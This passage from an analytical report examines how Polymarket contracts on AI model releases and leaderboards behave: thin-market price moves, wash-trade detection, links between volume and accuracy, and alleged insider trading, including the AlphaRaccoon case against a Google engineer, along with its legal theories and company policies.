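| 58 cents | 1,500 | $870 |

Polymarket displays 38%, the midpoint between the best bid of 36 cents and the lowest offer of 40 cents. A trader then spends $1,052 to buy every share offered at the three lowest prices. The lowest remaining offer is 58 cents, and the best bid is still 36. Because the gap is now more than 10 cents, the site displays the last trade price, 50%, instead of the midpoint. The forecast has risen 12 points without any news. If ten times as many shares had been for sale at each price, the same $1,052 would have bought 2,630 shares at 40 cents and left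 the display at 38%.

The buyer in the thin market paid an average of 45.7 cents for 2,300 shares. If the true chance is still 38%, the shares are worth $874, so moving the price cost about $178 in expected losses. Other traders can profit by selling Yes at the inflated price, and the buyer has to keep buying from them to hold it there. Traders may take a while to notice the inflated price in a contract that only a hundred people have ever traded.

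### What volume counts

A market can have a large volume even if few shares were available when someone read the price, because much trading happens when the answer is practically known. In one of the last trades that Struct lists for GPT-5 by August 15, an account sold 14,831 Yes shares at 99.9 cents each. The trade added roughly $14,800 to the volume but no new information about GPT-5. The buyers stood to make a tenth of a cent per share, or less than $15 in total.

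Struct also records $447,000 in trading on whether the French company Mistral AI would lead at the end of the year. Good Judgment Open asked a similar question about November 14, and its final forecast was 0% for all companies other than Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Heavy trading on such an unlikely winner can provide little information about who will win.

Some volume comes from wash trades, in which accounts trade with themselves or each other without really changing anyone's position. Fan and colleagues looked for them with a method developed by Sirolly and co-authors. Each account starts with a score equal to the fraction of its trading that was in markets where it closed its position. The method then repeatedly replaces each account's score with the average of its starting score and the current scores of the accounts it traded with, weighted by shares, until the scores stabilize.

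Two accounts that always close their positions and trade only with each other start with a score of 1 and stay there. A professional dealer might also close every position, but trade with customers who hold their shares to the end. If those customers trade only with the dealer, the dealer's score settles at 2/3 and theirs at 1/3. A threshold between 2/3 and 1 therefore separates the wash traders from the dealer.

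Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the geopolitical markets they studied. There is no equivalent estimate for the AI contracts.

### Does more money mean more accuracy?

Schwarz tested this on 6,797 Polymarket and Kalshi markets that might be useful to someone, after filtering out sports, cryptocurrency prices and similar subjects. Most of the markets were from January 2024 to March 2026. For those that had settled, Schwarz measured accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Higher volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no statistically significant link in shorter markets.

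Schwarz suggests two reasons. The busiest short markets may be the most entertaining ones, with less informed traders, and high volume may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each. The year-end leaderboard market ran long enough to fall in the group with a link, but a contract on a single August day did not.

The size of individual trades doesn't settle the matter either. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025 and fitted the equation

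logit(true chance) = a + b × logit(price), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

When a is near zero, prices are too close to 50% if b is above 1 and too extreme if b is below 1. On Kalshi's political contracts, b was 1.19 for single-share trades and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 shares, so the large trades took place at less accurate prices. On Polymarket, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

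Subject and timing also mattered. For Kalshi politics markets a week before the outcome, b was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a chance of about 83%. For Kalshi weather markets in the last hour, b was 0.69, and the same price corresponded to 64%. Le put technology launches in a leftover category and fitted no curve to them, so it is unclear whether AI prices need correcting, or in which direction.

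Having a few well-informed people among the traders probably matters more than the total. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) summarizes a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts by Gómez-Cram and co-authors. They used a sign-randomization test, which randomly flips the direction of an account's bets many times to see how often luck alone would match its real record. They attribute most price discovery, the movement of prices toward the right answer, to 3.14% of accounts.

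If those accounts were spread evenly, the contract for a release by August 15 would have had about 35 of them and the one for August 5 alone about three. The contract on Mistral coming third, with 53 traders, would have had an 18% chance of having none. But skilled traders concentrate where there is money to win, which is another reason to distrust the smallest contracts.

### When a whale helps

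A trader with a large account, or whale, corrects a price if they know something other traders don't, and distorts it if they are mistaken or want to manipulate it. Both cause the same jump on the chart at first, but a correction should last, while a distortion should fade as others trade against it, provided they are paying attention and have enough money. A whale who knows more than other traders should also profit over many bets. One win is little evidence of such knowledge, since a whale who buys at 50 cents on a hunch wins half the time if the price is fair.

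There is no documented case from 2025 of a large account distorting the price of an AI contract. Someone could look for one in the public trading records by finding the large orders in each contract and checking the price an hour and a day later.

In the week of GPT-5's launch, Digital Money Box mentioned speculation that new accounts making large purchases in the GPT-5 markets belonged to insiders. It named no accounts and gave no amounts, so we can't tell from it how far those purchases moved the price. If the buyers were betting on a release that week, they were right, and their purchases pushed the price toward the correct outcome whether or not they had inside information. Later in the year, an account called AlphaRaccoon was also suspected of belonging to an insider.

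## Trading on non-public release information

Engineers, marketing staff, outside testers and reporters briefed under embargo may learn an AI model's release date days before the public does, and any of them could open a Polymarket account. Because the company sets the date, the only risk to someone who knows the plan is that it changes. Contracts on a single release day pay them best, because a share bought for 10 cents while others are guessing the date pays a dollar if the plan holds.

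Leaderboard contracts are harder to exploit because the votes of strangers settle them, as GPT-5.2's poor ranking showed.

Every trade on Polymarket is public, but the accounts don't identify their owners, so most of the evidence from 2025 consists of well-timed bets by unknown people. OpenAI has confirmed that one employee misused confidential information on prediction markets. Prosecutors have charged a Google engineer, but the case does not concern an AI model.

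### Well-timed bets

The four accounts that together made over $13,000 betting on GPT-5.2's release are weak evidence of insider trading. According to The Information, they were among a handful that placed such bets in the week before the launch. But their average profit was a little over $3,000, and the deadline for the bet was December 13, two days after the release, so traders could have made a decent guess without inside information.

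The bets on OpenAI's web browser in October 2025 look more suspicious. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 new accounts bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. That is an average of about $24,000 per account, which is a lot for a first bet. The figures come from Unusual Whales, a financial data company, whose chief executive, Matt Saincome, calls the clustering "the tell." But one person could own all 13 accounts, and the report would also need to show how many new accounts bet the other way before we could judge the cluster.

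Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events, based on factors such as the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The trades go back to March 2023, so the count isn't limited to 2025. Two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, for example, a new account bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never bet again. An insider might do that, but so might someone following the news, because the press was covering talks about Altman's return that weekend.

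### What a screen can detect

The law professors Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir screened trading across all of Polymarket. They scored each account's position in a market on five signals:

- the size of the bet compared with other traders' bets
- its size compared with the same account's usual bets
- its profit
- how soon before the event the account placed it
- how consistently the account bet in one direction

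The positions they flagged won 69.9% of the time, and they put the unusual profits at $143 million.

Because profit is one of the five signals, the flagged positions were bound to win more often than average. A win rate is also hard to interpret without the prices paid. Someone who buys only fairly priced favorites at 70 cents wins 70% of the time and, on average, makes no profit. The $143 million is therefore an estimate of profits from trades that look informed, across every subject on the site.

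Even a good screen flags many innocent people when insiders are rare. Suppose 1,000 accounts trade a contract and 10 of them belong to insiders. A screen that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other accounts will flag about 20 innocent traders. Some of these will have been lucky, and others will be skilled traders, like the small group of accounts that Gómez-Cram and co-authors credit with most price discovery.

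A well-timed bet on an AI release is more likely to have an innocent explanation than one on, say, a secret military raid, because traders can act on public clues. A trader who bet early because of Altman's hints about GPT-5 or the sightings of Gemini 3 would leave the same record on the blockchain as an employee who bet after seeing the launch calendar.

Nechepurenko tried to measure leakage from prices instead of accounts, by scoring how much of a market's price movement came before the news was public. Only 88 of 12,708 candidate markets (0.7%) yielded a usable score. The score requires a clear moment when the public learned the answer. For Gemini 3, that moment could be Google's announcement or the first sighting by a user, and a purchase made between the two would look like either a leak or a reaction to public news, depending on which was chosen.

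### A dismissal at OpenAI

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating their activity on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets," and gave Polymarket as an example. OpenAI didn't publish the employee's name or trades.

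This is much stronger evidence than any pattern of bets, because an employer can question the employee and check who had access to what. But without seeing the trades, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which contracts were involved, whether the bets took place in 2025, whether the employee owned any of the accounts that Unusual Whales flagged, or whether the trades moved a forecast.

### The AlphaRaccoon case

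The Polymarket account AlphaRaccoon became famous on December 4, 2025, when Google published its Year in Search, a list of the year's most popular searches. The account made a reported $1.15 million within a day. Gizmodo cited a Forbes report that it had bet correctly in 22 of 23 Google markets, including one where it gained nearly 20 times its stake by betting that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person.

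The chance of getting 22 of 23 bets right by luck depends on the odds. If the bets were independent and all cost 50 cents a share, luck would produce a record at least that good about once in 350,000 tries. At 80 cents, it would happen about once in 25. But the bets weren't independent, since D4vd's first place settled every contract on who would be first. The long-odds win on D4vd was harder to explain as luck, and users on Discord and X speculated that the account belonged to a Google insider. Their suspicion preceded the government's case and, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, helped inform it.

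On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) that Spagnuolo ran the AlphaRaccoon account and traded after looking at confidential search data in an internal tool. The allegations have not been proved in court. Spagnuolo entered no plea at the first hearing and was released on a $2.25 million bond, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026).

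*Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the amounts of several bets from the complaint. The table shows three of them, all against people who did not finish first. The profits are calculated assuming that the complaint's "implied probability" is the average price of a No share.

| Bet | Staked | Average price of No | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori not first | $937,688 | 85 cents | $165,000 |
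| Pope Leo XIV not first | $613,587 | 56 cents | $482,000 |
| Donald Trump not first | $509,149 | 90 cents | $57,000 |

Together these come to about $704,000, so more than half of the alleged profit came from betting against favorites that lost. Such bets attract less attention than picking an obscure winner.

AlphaRaccoon also reportedly made over $150,000 by betting on the exact day Google would launch Gemini 3. That would be the largest known gain by a suspected insider on a 2025 model release, but the sums in the criminal case don't include it. According to Lee's quotations, the $2,754,092 that the account allegedly risked and the profit of about $1.2 million both relate to some 25 Year in Search outcomes. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention Gemini 3, although its launch on November 18 fell within the period of the alleged trades. A conviction would make the Gemini bet look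 much more suspicious, but it wouldn't establish that Spagnuolo had inside information about the launch.

Google says the internal tool was open to all its employees (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). If so, any of them could have made these trades.

### Was it illegal?

The charge of commodities fraud rests on section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act and on Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. Both were in force well before 2025. The government reads them as forbidding anyone to trade swaps on important non-public information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential, and it counts Polymarket's contracts as swaps, a type of financial contract. Under this theory, an outsider who works out a release date from public clues may trade on it, because knowing more than other traders isn't an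 offense.

Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges on September 2, 2026. Wired's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), gives three arguments:

- Contracts on search rankings are bets, and a definition of swaps broad enough to include them would also cover charity raffles and ping-pong matches.
- U.S. law doesn't reach an Italian citizen in Zurich trading on a site that is closed to Americans and run by a company ostensibly based in Panama.
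- The search data had no commercial value to Google.

The third argument matters for the wire fraud charge, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. Prosecutors seem to have expected this argument. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a law firm note, points out that the complaint describes how an early leak could cause Google to lose readers, press coverage and advertising.

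Prosecutors would probably have an easier case on two of these points if the information were an AI company's release date, because the launch of a major model has obvious economic consequences and companies spend money to keep the date secret. The argument about location would depend on the person. An OpenAI employee trading from California couldn't use the argument about Zurich, but would have been using a site that didn't accept American customers.

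By early December 2026, news outlets had reported no ruling on Spagnuolo's motion. A related case against Gannon Van Dyke, a former special forces soldier, is further along. He allegedly made over $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before a raid that Van Dyke helped plan. Defense lawyers again argued that this was gambling, but Fisher (2026), in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*, reports that Judge Margaret Garnett seemed unconvinced at an October hearing. Prosecutors call the Maduro contracts "inherently economic" and say they are swaps even under one federal appeals court's test, according to Tupikova (2026), in *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*. Jury selection began on December 7, and Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports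 that whether the contracts are swaps was left for the trial. A decision there wouldn't settle Spagnuolo's case, but it would be the first indication of whether the theory that these contracts are swaps can succeed in court.

### Company policies and Polymarket's rules

OpenAI's policies prohibit employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Google says betting on such information is a serious breach of its policies. Other companies' policies may not have covered prediction markets as clearly. The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were making sure their old rules on stock trading also applied to these markets. After the charges against Spagnuolo, Debevoise advised companies to define confidential information broadly enough to include product launches and platform rankings, the subjects of the AI contracts.

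Accounts of Polymarket's rules conflict. In December 2025 Gizmodo wrote that no explicit rules bound traders on sites like Polymarket, but at Van Dyke's hearing Judge Garnett said that everyone on the site must sign an agreement not to bet on inside information. Van Dyke's alleged bets came before the raid in January 2026, so if Garnett was describing the terms in force at the time of those bets, Polymarket already had some ban when AlphaRaccoon was trading or shortly afterward. By May 2026 Polymarket had rewritten its rules to state clearly that users may not trade a contract if they might have confidential information about it or could influence its outcome.

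Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, made insiders sound welcome. In 2025 he told Axios that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market," according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. When *60 Minutes* asked him about trading on inside information, he said it was good for people to have an edge. After the charges against Spagnuolo, Polymarket emphasized that it had cooperated with the authorities.

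### Do insiders improve the forecast?

Coplan argues that people use the price to learn what will happen, and that an insider who buys on good information makes it more accurate. One user on X defended AlphaRaccoon by saying the market price had reflected the answer before the public knew it. On this view, the other traders' losses pay for information that readers get for free.

The benefit depends heavily on when the insider trades. Suppose a contract runs for 60 days on an event that does happen, and the price stays at 0.30 until an insider lifts it to 0.80 for the last day. Without the insider, the average Brier score is (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. With the insider it is

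(59 × 0.49 + 1 × 0.04) / 60 = 0.4825

which is hardly better. If the insider had lifted the price halfway through, the score would have been 0.265. A reporter deciding whether to cancel dinner might value the last-day warning, but someone planning around the release needed it weeks earlier. The accounts that bet on OpenAI's browser arrived in the last 40 hours.

AlphaRaccoon allegedly started betting on October 15, seven weeks before Google published its results. But early inside information can be wrong. According to the complaint, Spagnuolo first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to finish first, then placed new bets after the internal data showed D4vd ahead. Release dates can also slip, so an employee who trades on a planned date can move the price toward the wrong date.

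An insider's bets don't always persuade other traders. AlphaRaccoon's stake against Pope Leo would have bought about 1.1 million No shares at an average price of 56 cents, which implies a 44% chance that the Pope would finish first. The average doesn't show how the price moved. Still, many people took the other side of a very large bet by an account that, if the allegations are true, had seen Google's data.

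Traders who learn that they are often trading against insiders may demand better prices or leave. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, based on public information, and a dealer who wants to break even offers to buy and sell Yes shares. Some customers are insiders who know the answer, and the rest buy or sell at random. The dealer must set prices that account for the chance that any customer is an insider.

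| Insiders among customers | Dealer buys Yes at | Dealer sells Yes at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| 10% | 26 cents | 34 cents |
| 20% | 22 cents | 39 cents |
| 30% | 19 cents | 44 cents |

When 20% of traders are insiders, an ordinary buyer pays 39 cents for a share that public information values at 30. Some ordinary traders will stop trading, which raises the proportion of insiders and widens the gap. The contract then has fewer people to correct ordinary mistakes, such as the misreading of the leaderboard in August. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the AI markets of 2025. Over a thousand accounts traded each of the larger GPT-5 contracts, despite speculation about insiders during release week.

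Insider trading also harms employers, because competitors can use a price that reveals a launch date to schedule their own launches. A company can respond by telling fewer employees the date or by moving the launch. If it moves the launch, a price based on the old date becomes wrong.
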